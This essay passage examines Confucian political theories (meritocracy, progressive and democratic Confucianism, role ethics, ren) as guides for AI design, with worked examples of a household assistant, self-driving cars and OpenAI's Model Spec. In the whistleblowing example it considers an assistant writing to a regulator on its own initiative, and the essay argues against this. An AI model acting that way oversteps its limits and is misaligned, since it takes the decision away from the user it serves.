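Zhu connects this claim with the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 argument that some technologies seem to require particular political arrangements. Zhu suspects that Winner would side with Bell and Wang, and would expect AI to go on serving people only under "more centralized or even authoritarian" government. Zhu does not defend authoritarian government, but the remark still goes further than the sentence Zhu quotes from Bell and Wang, in which they call for strength without saying how the organisation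 should gain or lose power.

A strong regulator does not need an authoritarian government, since elected governments have long had nuclear inspectors who can close a power station. Bell's better argument is that a country's leaders need experience and patience to deal with dangerous AI, and he challenges his critics to explain why elected leaders would handle it better. Landa and Pevnick concede that the usual objections to meritocracy do not refute the claim that meritocracies plan further ahead.

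But an organisation that controlled the most powerful machines would be unusually hard to remove. Landa and Pevnick note that fear of an uprising limits how far unelected rulers can exploit their subjects, and that the public's power to rise up may depend on technology. Rulers with obedient AI systems to watch and police the population would have much less to fear, so people might have no protection from the organisation, even if it protected them from machines.

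*Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) argues that China's tradition of sage-kings helps to legitimise strong state leadership over AI. Rising living standards might produce the same trust in that leadership, but critics of Confucian AI expect Confucian ideas to be used politically in this way.

### A machine that governs better

If an AI system produced better policies than any official, it would meet the Confucian requirement of competence. Confucians also expect rulers to improve people by example. Confucius compared a ruler who governs by virtue to the pole star, which keeps its place while the other stars turn around it. Bai hopes that members of his proposed upper house would inspire other citizens.

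Confucius also said that an exemplary person is not a vessel, that is, a tool with a particular use. *Confucianism in and for the Modern World* infers that AI cannot be such a person if it is only a vessel, and reports that many Confucian scholars regard "Confucian AI" as a contradiction in terms. General-purpose models now have so many uses that the objection needs another basis, such as a claim that they have no character to cultivate.

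Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, holds that AI cannot replace human teachers, who teach partly by setting a good example. The same reasoning should apply to rulers. An official who turns down a bribe shows other people that they could too. People learn nothing about resisting temptation from a machine that has no use for money, although years of fair treatment by it might teach them to expect fairness from officials.

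Putting a machine at the top would also undermine Bai's defence of hierarchy, which depends on everyone having a chance to rise, because a person from a poor family might still become a minister but no one could rise to the position held by the AI system.

Officials who tell voters that power should go to the most competent would have to explain why they shouldn't step down for a more competent machine. If they answered that people must be able to question and remove their rulers, voters could demand the same of them. The answer that best fits their theory is that merit includes virtue and that the machine lacks it. But their claim to rule would then rest on the quality that their selection process measures worst. If their scores tracked virtue as weakly as in the example, about 39 per cent of them would be less virtuous than the average candidate.

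## Progressive and democratic Confucianism

The main weakness of political meritocracy is that examinations cannot identify virtuous officials without error. Stephen Angle argues that laws and other people's rights should limit even officials known to be virtuous, and that Confucians have their own reasons for wanting this. He calls his position progressive Confucianism. In *Replacing Liberal Confucianism with Progressive Confucianism* (2019), he defines it as a commitment to continue developing the tradition under modern conditions, keeping old institutions only where they still promote central Confucian values. Joseph Chan, Sungmoon Kim and Sor-hoon Tan also want Confucians to support democracy, though each gives a different reason.

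### Limits on the virtuous

Angle's argument develops an idea of Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), a philosopher who left mainland China in 1949 and taught in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Mou distinguished a person's inner moral freedom from the political structures that protect it, and held that nobody can fully realise the first without the second. Moral freedom therefore has to restrict itself (*ziwo kanxian*) by accepting laws that bind everyone, however virtuous. Many readers found this mysterious. Bai, reviewing Angle's *Contemporary Confucian Political Philosophy*, sets out the clearer version in Angle's 2012 book:

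1. Confucians seek full virtue.
2. Nobody can reach it alone, because people develop virtue through their relationships. The process is complete only when everyone becomes a sage.
3. People develop virtue by exercising moral judgment themselves, in public life as well as at home.
4. A morally superior person who imposed their own judgment on others would deprive them of this.
5. Even the best person must therefore accept limits, and a constitution, laws and rights make those limits reliable.

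If the argument works, Confucianism requires rights rather than merely tolerating them. Bai thinks a simpler argument would do, since Confucian texts already admit that sages make mistakes. But if fallibility were the only reason to limit a model, a company convinced that its model always judged rightly could remove the limits. On Angle's argument, the company would have to keep them, because people do not develop judgment if a perfect adviser decides everything for them.

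An example in Chan's *Moral Autonomy, Civil Liberties, and Confucianism* (2002) challenges the third step of Angle's argument. An emperor forces an official to choose between helping with his crimes and dying in protest, and the official protests and dies. The official had no rights, yet he showed as much virtue as any Confucian could ask for. Angle could answer that his argument concerns everybody and that few people are capable of martyrdom. The emperor also needed limits for the sake of his own character.

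That answer depends on Angle's account of oppression. In Bai's summary, Angle thinks oppression damages character in three ways. It makes ordinary virtues harder to acquire. It encourages "burdened virtues", traits that help people cope with oppression but would be faults elsewhere. It also gives vices to the people on top. In the three-generation household, the daughter-in-law may have learned never to mention what she wants, and the grandfather may have forgotten how to accept a refusal. Huaiyu Wang treated this as a liberal criticism of Confucianism. Angle replies that it is a Confucian one, because it objects to whatever stops people from becoming fully moral.

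Angle defends hierarchies that do not oppress, and holds that "Deference never properly calls for rigid submission". Mou was more conservative and insisted that modern Confucians keep the traditional norms between fathers and sons and between husbands and wives. Mou's idea of self-restriction therefore limited rulers but did little to change the position of husbands. Angle thinks Mou had not thought through what modern society requires. He wants Confucians to accept gender equality "for Confucian reasons" (quoted in Kashef 2025, *Angle's New Book Debates Critical Questions About Confucianism*).

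### Rights for when relationships fail

Chan is a political theorist and a perfectionist, meaning that he thinks the state should help people to live well. According to Wall (2014), in *Review of Chan, Confucian Perfectionism*, Chan's ideal society does not need human rights because its members already treat one another well. Rights are "an instrumental fallback apparatus" for when virtuous relationships have broken down. Chan worries that people who talk constantly about their rights lose other ways of discussing what they owe each other.

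Wall objects that if people need a right only in bad conditions, they do not have it simply because they are human. He suggests that Chan stop calling these human rights and defend them as individual rights that suit most real societies. This would change little for the people who rely on them. More importantly, a fallback has to exist before anyone needs it, because a daughter-in-law can hardly negotiate a right to refuse once the family has stopped listening to her.

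In his 2002 article, Chan also asks how much freedom the classical texts support by themselves. He finds moral autonomy in them, meaning that people should reflect on morality and act on it because they endorse it. Confucius despised the "honest village people" who behave well only to please their neighbours, and Chan argues that an oppressive society produces many such people. But moral autonomy is compatible with mild censorship, and with an arranged marriage if the son or daughter sincerely believes in obeying their parents.

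Chan therefore adds personal autonomy, the freedom to choose one's own path from a range of worthwhile options. He calls this an internal revision, which responds to modern conditions without changing the doctrine. Autonomy is one value among several, and concern for someone's well-being can outweigh it. If the Tuesday class were in ballroom dancing and the grandfather considered dancing a waste of time, the older view would require the daughter-in-law to show that dancing was good for her, while the revised view would already count her choice in its favour.

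### Democracy without an official philosophy

The third theory begins with citizens rather than sages. In *Public Reason Confucianism* (2016), Sungmoon Kim describes a dilemma for Confucian democrats. They want the state to favour Confucian values, but they also accept that citizens disagree about how to live and should have an equal say. Confucian meritocrats avoid this dilemma by giving up political equality. Kim replies that they then have no good reason to hold elections, even for a lower house, and that if only results matter, they might as well support a benevolent monarch.

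Kim's solution relies on public reason, the reasons that citizens with different beliefs can offer one another when they make laws. He argues that these reasons have a Confucian character in East Asia because people of many religions still share habits such as respect for elders and devotion to parents. In a debate about leave for family carers, for example, a Korean Christian could accept that children owe their parents care without regarding Confucius as an authority. Kim bases equal political rights on the classical belief that everyone has the potential to become good. He wants elected legislators to make the laws and courts to review them.

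Kim's theory suits South Korea much better than places where few people share these habits. It also depends on the habits lasting. If young Koreans stop feeling that they owe their parents anything special, public reason in South Korea will become less Confucian, and Kim's theory gives the state no authority to reverse the change.

Sor-hoon Tan (2004), in *Confucian democracy*, combines Confucian ideas with those of the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a way of living together as well as a method of choosing governments. Both hold that people become who they are in a community. Tan (2022), in *The crisis of liberal democracy and the Confucian challenge*, argues that democracy can take forms other than existing liberal democracy, and joins Dewey's democratic values to the Confucian ideals of personal cultivation and virtuous government. On this view, people improve partly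 by taking part in common decisions, so a wise committee that made those decisions for them would harm them.

Kim points out that Deweyan Confucians such as David Hall and Roger Ames do not believe in one objectively good life, but still want politics to help people grow morally. He also thinks Hall and Ames are too tolerant of rule by an elite, a position Tan has criticised. Combining Confucius's ideas with Dewey's does not settle how equal the members of the community should be.

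### Whether the Confucian part does any work

Traditionalists suspect that all these writers chose liberal conclusions first and found Confucian support for them afterwards. When Jiang Qing published an English version of his plan for a three-house legislature, three of his four commentators considered themselves Confucians. In his reply, Jiang treated them as representatives of liberalism and, according to Angle, conceded nothing. Angle objects that this rules out in advance any modern development of Confucianism except Jiang's own.

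Tang Wenming, a Confucian philosopher at Tsinghua University, thinks self-restriction let Mou endorse liberal democracy without working out which institutions had to change, or how the new ones would support Confucian values. Angle largely agrees, and says that progressive Confucians must develop institutions of their own. Bai doubts that Angle has done so. He asks whether this kind of Confucianism can be more than a "cheerleader" for liberal democracy, and dismisses Angle's additions as "tinkering".

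The opposite complaint is that liberals can have everything worthwhile in these theories without Confucius. *Confucianism, Perfectionism, and Liberal Society* (Mang 2017) explains why this complaint is hard to avoid. A Confucian theory for a liberal society should be acceptable to people with many different beliefs and still be recognisably Confucian. Nearly everyone agrees that human relationships contribute to a good life, but far fewer agree that filial piety does, and Chan himself says that nobody should defend a policy on the ground that filial piety is central to Confucianism. A policy that everyone can accept may therefore have nothing especially Confucian about it.

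The philosopher Jiwei Ci concludes that Chan's theory is no longer Confucian. Mang defends it up to a point, because Chan uses Confucian ideas to identify and correct faults in liberal politics. But Mang thinks a liberal state should not actively promote Confucian values, any more than it should promote Christian ones. Wall also objects that words such as "benevolence" get much of their content from the tradition, and may be too vague to guide policy without it.

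One critic of Kim's later work argues that his constitution would stay much the same if he replaced the word "Confucian" with "Daoist" or "Christian". Kim answers that meritocrats also borrow from outside Confucianism. Traditional Confucians knew only monarchy, and John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek had thought of an upper house chosen for ability long before Bai and Bell. This is a fair reply to meritocrats, but it does not weaken a liberal's position, since a liberal can agree that both sides borrowed.

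The order in which Angle reached his conclusions does not matter if the steps of his argument hold. The argument also leads to some conclusions a liberal would not reach, which makes it less suspicious. Angle wants the state to teach virtue through Confucian texts and rituals, he is open to alternatives to one person, one vote, and he would discourage people from claiming their rights over slight injuries. Chan would add an unelected second chamber. These proposals are the clearest signs that the theories are Confucian, and the ones critics of hierarchy will like least.

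### Reporting a manager

Suppose the daughter-in-law works for a heating company. Her manager charges customers for boiler inspections that nobody carried out, and the owner, pleased with the income, asks no questions. She asks an AI assistant how to report the manager. The table shows what the assistant might advise under three sets of instructions.

| | Three Bonds | Classical role ethics | Progressive Confucianism |
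|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the assistant | Treat the manager as a ruler and the employee as his minister | Help her act as a good employee would in her situation | Respect roles, but let no rank shield serious wrongdoing |
| What to do first | Raise the matter with him respectfully | Raise it with him, and refuse to sign false invoices | Keep a record of what she saw, and consider whether warning him is safe |
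| If he ignores her | Resign | Go to the owner, or resign | Report him to the regulator, after advice on her legal protection |
| Reporting outside the company | Discouraged | Unsettled | Available from the start |

The first column follows the *Baihutong*, which let ministers remonstrate and leave. An assistant that followed Han Fei would not even suggest resigning. If the manager were stealing from the owner, loyalty to the owner under the Three Bonds would be a reason to report him. But the doctrine protects wrongdoing that benefits the person at the top. Here the victims are customers, who have no place in the three pairs.

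Classical role ethics gives better advice, and Xunzi's rule to follow the Way rather than the lord supports her refusal to sign. The story of the stolen sheep does not help the manager, because it concerns fathers and sons. But the texts offer little guidance on going to an outside authority, and commentators were still arguing about Yuan Xuan's accusation against his duke many centuries later. Speaking to the manager first is also riskier than a son remonstrating with his father, since the manager could destroy the invoices and dismiss her.

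The progressive answer uses Angle's distinction between serious and slight violations, and Chan's idea that rights take over when a relationship fails. It also needs Chan's revision of the classical Confucian view, which he says would defend a freedom only because it lets people do something good. An assistant that reasoned in the classical way would have to decide whether the manager was guilty before it helped the person making the report, having heard only one side. A right to report in good faith also covers people who turn out to be mistaken, and leaves the question of guilt to an investigator.

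Self-restriction would limit the assistant too. If it became convinced of the fraud, it might want to write to the regulator itself. The fourth step of Angle's argument implies that it should explain the options and leave the decision to her. But a customer with a faulty boiler could be hurt while she decides, and the assistant should tell her so plainly.

An assistant with no Confucian instructions would probably direct her to the same regulator. The progressive Confucian one would give different reasons and some different advice on what to say. It might point out that keeping quiet is changing her and her colleagues, who have learned not to look at the invoices. It would also treat the manager as someone who could still reform, and so suggest that she report what she saw and leave out her opinion of him.

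The advice itself changes more when the wrong is small. Suppose the manager had left only $12 out of her pay one week. Many assistants would explain how to file a wage complaint, whereas this one would suggest talking to him. That is usually sensible, but it would be bad advice if he were withholding $12 a week from each of 30 employees, or $18,720 a year, because each employee would see only a slight injury. Angle's concern with structural oppression gives the assistant a reason to ask whether the same thing has happened to anyone else. A designer who copied only Angle's advice about slight injuries would leave that question out.

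### Choosing a strand

Most developers would choose the third set of instructions, but they would have to explain why. If they chose it because it treats people as equals, they applied a standard from outside Confucianism and took only some of the wording from the tradition. If they chose it because they think Confucianism is really about the moral growth of every person, they took a side in a dispute among Confucians. Bai says Angle's statement of the core ideal represents only some later schools. The scholar Bao Wenxin finds that belief in a steadily improving society was not mainstream in traditional Confucianism. Angle partly accepts this, though he sees a basis for the belief in Neo-Confucian ideas about unceasing creation.

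A developer might prefer to judge the tradition by *ren* (humaneness), as the philosopher Huang Yushun does when he says that an institution is proper only if it is based on *ren*. Mencius set a precedent when he said that it would be better to have no *Book of Documents* than to believe all of it. He accepted only two or three passages of its chapter on King Wu's war against the Shang. The chapter described enough blood to carry away the soldiers' pestles, which Mencius could not believe of a supremely humane king fighting a supremely inhumane one.

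Mencius's example shows that selecting passages by *ren* is thoroughly Confucian, but also dangerous. He rejected a report of a massacre because it did not fit his opinion of the victor. A developer who uses the same principle to remove the harsh passages about daughters-in-law may build a better assistant, but should not conclude that the tradition treated daughters-in-law kindly.

Traditionalists and liberals also select from their traditions, so progressive Confucians are not especially at fault for doing so. Anyone who builds on the Three Bonds has to set aside what Mencius told King Xuan about killing a tyrant, and liberals seldom adopt Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Selection becomes a problem when developers do not say what standard they used to select, because users then cannot argue with that standard.

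Kim's theory suggests letting citizens choose, through public debate and elected legislatures. A company that sells one assistant in many countries has no such public to consult, and its customers do not elect it. In the address *Philosophizing in the Era of AI*, Heisook Kim (2025) recommends dialogue between cultures that includes people whom data collection has tended to leave out and keeps its results open to revision. Heisook Kim also says that an assistant speaking Korean must develop the moral sensitivity that honorifics require. Openness to revision can conflict with this sensitivity, because the daughter-in-law might want the sensitivity to rank revised while the grandfather considers it the purpose of good manners.

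A developer can avoid choosing a strand by telling a language model just to follow Confucian values. The model then has to choose one, and may choose differently when the manager asks for help than when the employee does. The word "Confucian" also commits the company to very little, because an update could replace the third set of instructions with the first and the product's description would still be true.

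## Whether reciprocity, revision and ren can limit a machine's role

Whichever strand of Confucianism a company chooses for its assistant, it will probably defend the choice with replies that defenders of Confucian roles first made about people: a role binds both parties, people can revise it, and *ren* (humaneness) limits what it may require. These replies depend on things that people in roles do, such as complaining, leaving and changing their minds. If a machine can't do these things, the replies hold only if somebody else does them.

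### What people owe a machine

Mencius held that a minister need not wear mourning for a former ruler who had mistreated him. Refusing to mourn works as a penalty because the minister suffers from the treatment, notices it and has something to withhold. A household machine assistant does not suffer when the grandfather shouts at it, and the family would return it if it withheld anything.

Tae Wan Kim, who teaches business ethics, includes this imbalance in a proposal. Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots and Rights* (2023) reports that he would give robots no rights but would treat them as "rites bearers", with obligations that come from their roles. Kim thinks rights set people and robots against each other, whereas role obligations encourage teamwork. He still thinks people should treat robots well, because they degrade themselves by mistreating machines made in their own image.

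Kim borrows the philosopher Craig Ihara's comparison with a basketball team. If a player fails to pass to an unmarked teammate, the whole team can complain without anyone claiming a right to the ball. Duties can therefore be mutual without rights. Unlike a robot, though, a player whom the others always ignore can join another team. If people neglect their duties to a robot, nothing happens to them unless other people object. If the robot neglects its duties, people retrain it or switch it off. The duties are reciprocal, but a breach by the people never releases the robot from its own.

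This is no injustice to a robot without welfare, but it removes a protection for other people. Mencius allowed officers to leave a ruler who killed the innocent, so a wrong to somebody else could end an officer's duty to serve. A designer can build the same condition into a machine to which nobody owes anything. Let `O` be the company that operates the assistant `M`, `D` the daughter-in-law, and `γ` the action ordered:

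`{operator_of(O, M), user_of(D, M)} ∧ {orders(O, γ), betrays(γ, D)} ⇒ refuse(M, γ)`

Suppose a supermarket pays the operator to have the assistant tell a user that its ready meals are the healthiest. Under this norm, the assistant refuses. But the operator may also control the assistant's norms and could delete this one overnight, whereas no king could delete his ministers' consciences. Someone outside the operator's company therefore has to penalize it for breaking the norm.

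### What a company owes its users

The duties a superior owes to subordinates fall most naturally on the developer or operator, which can change the product, pay compensation and appear in court. One of Kim's own examples, warehouse software, supports this. Kim accepts that the software may direct workers if it is competent and serves everyone involved, and wants the workers to be free to object. But only the employer can respond to an objection by slowing the work or raising pay.

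OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledges some duties of this kind in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains these commitments. The company promises that in its own products it will never use system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to compromise objectivity on purpose. It also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

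The promise about system messages would not cover a household assistant that another company built on OpenAI's model. OpenAI also names no penalty for breaking either commitment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal, so the company evidently expects courts and bad publicity to matter. Customers can also cancel, much as ministers could resign. But if the grandfather pays for the assistant, only he can cancel it, and the daughter-in-law has to live with it even if its maker has broken its word to her.

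### Cars that give way to each other

Reciprocity is easier to build in when the parties have the same rank. Zhu describes how Bell and Pei Wang apply the Confucian idea of deference (*rang*), or giving way, to self-driving cars. One approach lets each driver choose the car's ethical settings. Bell and Wang object that a considerate driver, whose car gives way even to reckless drivers, will find this unfair and start to behave worse. They conclude that deference works only if it is reciprocal, and Zhu suggests making it the default for all self-driving cars.

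The game of chicken shows why deference by some cars alone rewards the reckless. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, use it to model two drivers who meet head-on on a single-lane road. A driver who gets through without yielding gains `b`. A driver who yields loses time and gains `b − c`. If neither yields, they crash and gain nothing. With invented values of 10 for `b` and 2 for `c`, the first driver scores:

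| | Second driver goes straight | Second driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| First driver goes straight | 0 | 10 |
| First driver yields | 8 | 8 |

Going straight at a stranger risks a crash, but a driver who goes straight at a car that always yields is safe and earns 10 instead of 8. If reckless drivers can recognise such cars, perhaps by the sensors on the roof, they can go straight at those and yield to everyone else. They gain 2 points each time they meet one, while its considerate owner never scores more than 8.

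If every car yields, nobody can exploit the others, but when two cars meet, both pull over and each scores 8. If they took turns, one would score 10 and the other 8, an average of 9. A good default therefore needs a rule about who goes first as well as a rule to yield. Drivers also must not be able to switch the default off, because a single driver who did so would score 10 at every meeting.

Zhu adds that the default would create a moral hierarchy, with considerate drivers above selfish ones. The default would more likely hide the difference, since a selfish owner's car would yield just as other cars do.

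Other kinds of automation can destroy reciprocity. Shirado and colleagues had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet, in pairs, for ten rounds, and paid them more for arriving sooner. Some pairs had cars that swerved automatically at the last moment. This removed the risk of a head-on crash, so going straight was now at least as good as yielding, whatever the other driver did. The table shows how often pairs took turns giving way, with and without two ready-made messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!":

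| Cars | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |

In a further test, the harm to cooperation persisted after the researchers switched off the automatic steering. Automatic braking, by contrast, gave drivers more time and left the decision to them. This suggests that the effect on cooperation depends on whether a machine helps people to give way or decides for them. Both cars in a pair always had the same equipment, however, so the experiment did not test cars that give way among cars that do not.

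An assistant that quietly resolved every clash in the calendar might affect a family as the automatic steering affected the drivers, because the grandfather and his daughter-in-law would no longer have to ask each other for anything. An assistant that pointed out the clash and left them to settle it would be more like the automatic brake. Even then, if the daughter-in-law gives way on Tuesday, the family may come to expect it every week, while a driver who waits today may go first tomorrow.

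### Who may rewrite the role

People can revise a role by living it. Ames, quoted in *Role Ethics and Criticism*, writes that people can bring their relationships into clearer focus through "deliberate growth and articulation". The daughter-in-law can begin to change her role without anyone's permission, though the change will last only if her relatives accept it.

A company would be alarmed if its assistant did the same. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision. Under this rule, an assistant can suggest that a family reconsider its roles, but the company decides how to revise the assistant's role.

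OpenAI made such a revision on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the new version also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The model kept its role despite the change of name, however. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the chain of command, which settles whose instructions prevail, was fundamentally unchanged.

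Users can change parts of the role for themselves, depending on the type of rule:

| Type of rule | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | refusing to help make a bomb | OpenAI |
| User-level default | truthfulness and objectivity | developers and users, by explicit instruction |
| Guideline | tone | developers and users, even by implication |

The middle row suggests a useful rule for families. OpenAI wants defaults such as objectivity to change only on explicit instruction, so that they do not drift unnoticed. A designer could protect the equal standing of the adults in a household the same way. The assistant could put the grandfather first if the family told it to, but not because it had noticed the others deferring to him, so the family would at least have to discuss it.

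Users have much less say over the Spec itself. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The public can send feedback, and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more organised attempt to consult it. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. A model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec agreed with them about 80 per cent of the time.

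The researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the hierarchy. Participants did not review the Spec directly or check the final proposals. Like the people in Tiwald's reading of Mencius, they supplied evidence but did not make the decision.

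The 2026 revision could matter to the daughter-in-law because OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from the highest level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports a Claude model's view that it makes no practical difference. If it does make a difference, the user who overrides the principle may not be the person who suffers the side effects.

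The revision also added defaults for supporting human agency and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In most homes these defaults don't conflict. But in a family that has always deferred to its eldest member, supporting agency would favour the daughter-in-law's choice of evening, while following the norm could favour the eldest member's. Confucians would see this as a conflict between *yi* (rightness) and a rigid version of *li* (ritual propriety).

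A company that revises a machine's role can remove a bad norm from every home at once and publish what it changed, whereas a family's idea of a good daughter-in-law may shift for decades without anyone writing it down. But the company can introduce a bad norm just as quickly. Its models may also take time to follow the revised text, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec.

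### Just hierarchy

The reply from *ren* requires a judgement that can override a role. In their theory of just hierarchy, Bell and Wang try to state when a rank deserves respect. They think societies must choose between just and unjust hierarchies, not between hierarchy and equality. Ranks based on race, sex or caste are unjust. Others can be just if they serve a good purpose, and *Questions for Hierarchical Confucianism* describes the ranks that Bell and Wang favour as benefiting both parties, materially and morally.

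The purpose depends on the relation, as Princeton University Press explains in its summary of the book. Each relation has its own principle:

| Relation | Principle |
|---|---|
| Intimates | roles that shift |
| Citizens | service |
| States | reciprocity |
| Humans and animals | subordination without cruelty |
| Humans and machines | mastery by humans |

Under the family principle, a daughter-in-law can rise, though she may have to wait until she is a grandmother, whereas the relation with machines never changes. Bell and Wang called it a master–slave relation, but in a reply posted under *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, Bell suggests that "master-servant" might have been a better metaphor. Angle would prefer to think of all relations as degrees of kinship, guided by care, reciprocity and growth.

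Zhu uses the theory to argue that AI systems should be tools with a lower moral standing than people, and that people should judge them by whether they help users meet the obligations of their roles. A robot that does the housework so that adult children have time for their parents passes this test, but a cute robot that takes over all the care and wins the parents' affection away from their children does not. Bell has since suggested that designers could make such robots ugly.

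The test works less well if the role itself is bad. An assistant that helped the daughter-in-law have dinner ready at six every evening would pass if her family expects this of a good daughter-in-law. Zhu notices a similar problem with apps that track a partner's location, which may appeal to someone who cares about the partner's safety but can also help a user control and coerce the partner.

Zhu's answer relies on Bell's concession that roles need more basic moral principles outside them. Zhu also shows that this need arises in ordinary cases. If a patient refuses to take medicine, a care robot cannot determine from the doctor-patient relation whether to put the patient's health or freedom to choose first.

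The concession is important because Bell is one of the most determined defenders of hierarchy. But the principles he is surest of are too weak to help much within a household. His reply to Angle gives the basic rights against murder, slavery and genocide as examples of universal values, and cancelling an evening class violates none of these. A limit that protects the daughter-in-law has to cover smaller wrongs too, and defenders say that *ren* covers them.

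### Whether ren can stand apart from roles

A designer who wants *ren* to limit the assistant's role has to decide where the content of *ren* comes from. It could come from a standard that does not depend on roles, such as a rule against sacrificing one person's important interests to another's convenience. This rule would protect the daughter-in-law's class, but it would protect a lodger's class equally well, so her being a daughter-in-law adds nothing. The moral judgment would then rest on *ren*, with roles secondary.

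The designer could instead derive the demands of *ren* from the roles themselves. *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics* describes a reading on which roles supply a society's standards and *ren* may vary a good deal from role to role. Rosemont and Ames give this approach some support by calling family reverence the source of *ren*. But if *ren* takes its content from a role, the designer cannot use it to correct that role. If everyone in a family thinks that a humane daughter-in-law is home by six, *ren* will require her to be home by six.

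Ames would reject this choice. *The Bloomsbury Research Handbook of Early Chinese Ethics and Political Philosophy* explains that role ethics treats people as entirely relational, so no one can judge relationships from a position outside all of them. According to *On Confucian Role Ethics*, Ames understands virtue as skill in dealing with others rather than a capacity that each individual has separately. A cook who learned to taste from her mother's soup may one day notice that it needs salt, without relying on a theory of soup or just repeating her mother's opinion.

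Roles can also correct each other. The daughter-in-law is also a mother, a student and a friend, and the grandfather was once a young man with plans of his own. Because he knows how to be a good father, he may realize that he would want his own daughter to finish the course. Rosenlee's proposal that spouses treat each other as friends likewise uses one Confucian relation to reform another.

This is a good answer for people because it shows that a critic can stand outside one role without standing outside all of them. It is weaker where most of a society's roles share the same fault, as they did when nearly every role open to a woman placed her under a man. Ames can then appeal to growth, harmony or coherence, but someone has to decide whose growth counts. The grandfather may sincerely believe that the family grows closer by eating together at six. *Confucian Role Ethics in the 21st Century*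 stresses a commitment to growth in personal relationships, but a relationship can seem to grow while one person in it does not. If growth means that everyone must develop, it is an independent standard after all.

The answer transfers poorly to a machine whose norms a programmer writes by hand. A person can have a feel for *ren* without a formula, but the programmer has to write one, and that formula will either depend on the roles or be independent of them.

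A language model may pick up a feel for humane conduct in training, without a formula. Some developers rely on this more than others. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec, which consists of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Training for character is closer to what Ames means by skill, but the developer still has to test the result. Testers need a standard for judging whether the assistant's reply to the grandfather is humane, and they can't take it from the family whose roles are in dispute.

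Designers should therefore specify a machine's *ren* independently of its roles and accept that roles become secondary. Roles would still settle most of what the assistant does each day. In an example of Zhu's, a companion robot's role gives it greater duties to the elderly person it lives with than to other elderly people, partly because it knows that person's routine. It should still call an ambulance for a stranger who falls in the street, because *ren* sets a minimum for how it treats everyone. Role ethics alone is therefore not a complete morality for machines.

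An independent standard need not give the machine power over people either, since the assistant can refuse an inhumane order and do nothing more.

### The ranks that assistants already have

Defenders can also reply that deployed assistants already rank the people who instruct them, whatever ethic their makers prefer. OpenAI's chain of command puts the company's rules first, then the developer's instructions and then the user's. OpenAI argues that it would be judging morality for everyone if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society.

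This reply refutes the complaint that a Confucian design brings hierarchy into a technology that had none. A machine that takes instructions from several parties needs some order of precedence, and most people who use assistants have accepted one. The objection that the machine has duties and no rights is also not specific to Confucian designs.

It does not justify every basis for ranking people. The chain of command ranks people by their position in making and using the product. The grandfather and his daughter-in-law are both users, so it puts neither above the other, whereas a norm about elders would rank him above her. But a developer can also use the chain of command to apply that norm in the home. If the developer instructs the assistant to let the eldest person decide, that instruction outranks the daughter-in-law's objection, unless one of OpenAI's hard rules forbids it.

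The comparison also does not show that the existing ranks are just. OpenAI writes the rules at the top of its hierarchy, approves changes to them, and decides what to do with the public's advice. A user who thinks an assistant is badly governed can complain or cancel, but has no vote on who writes its rules.
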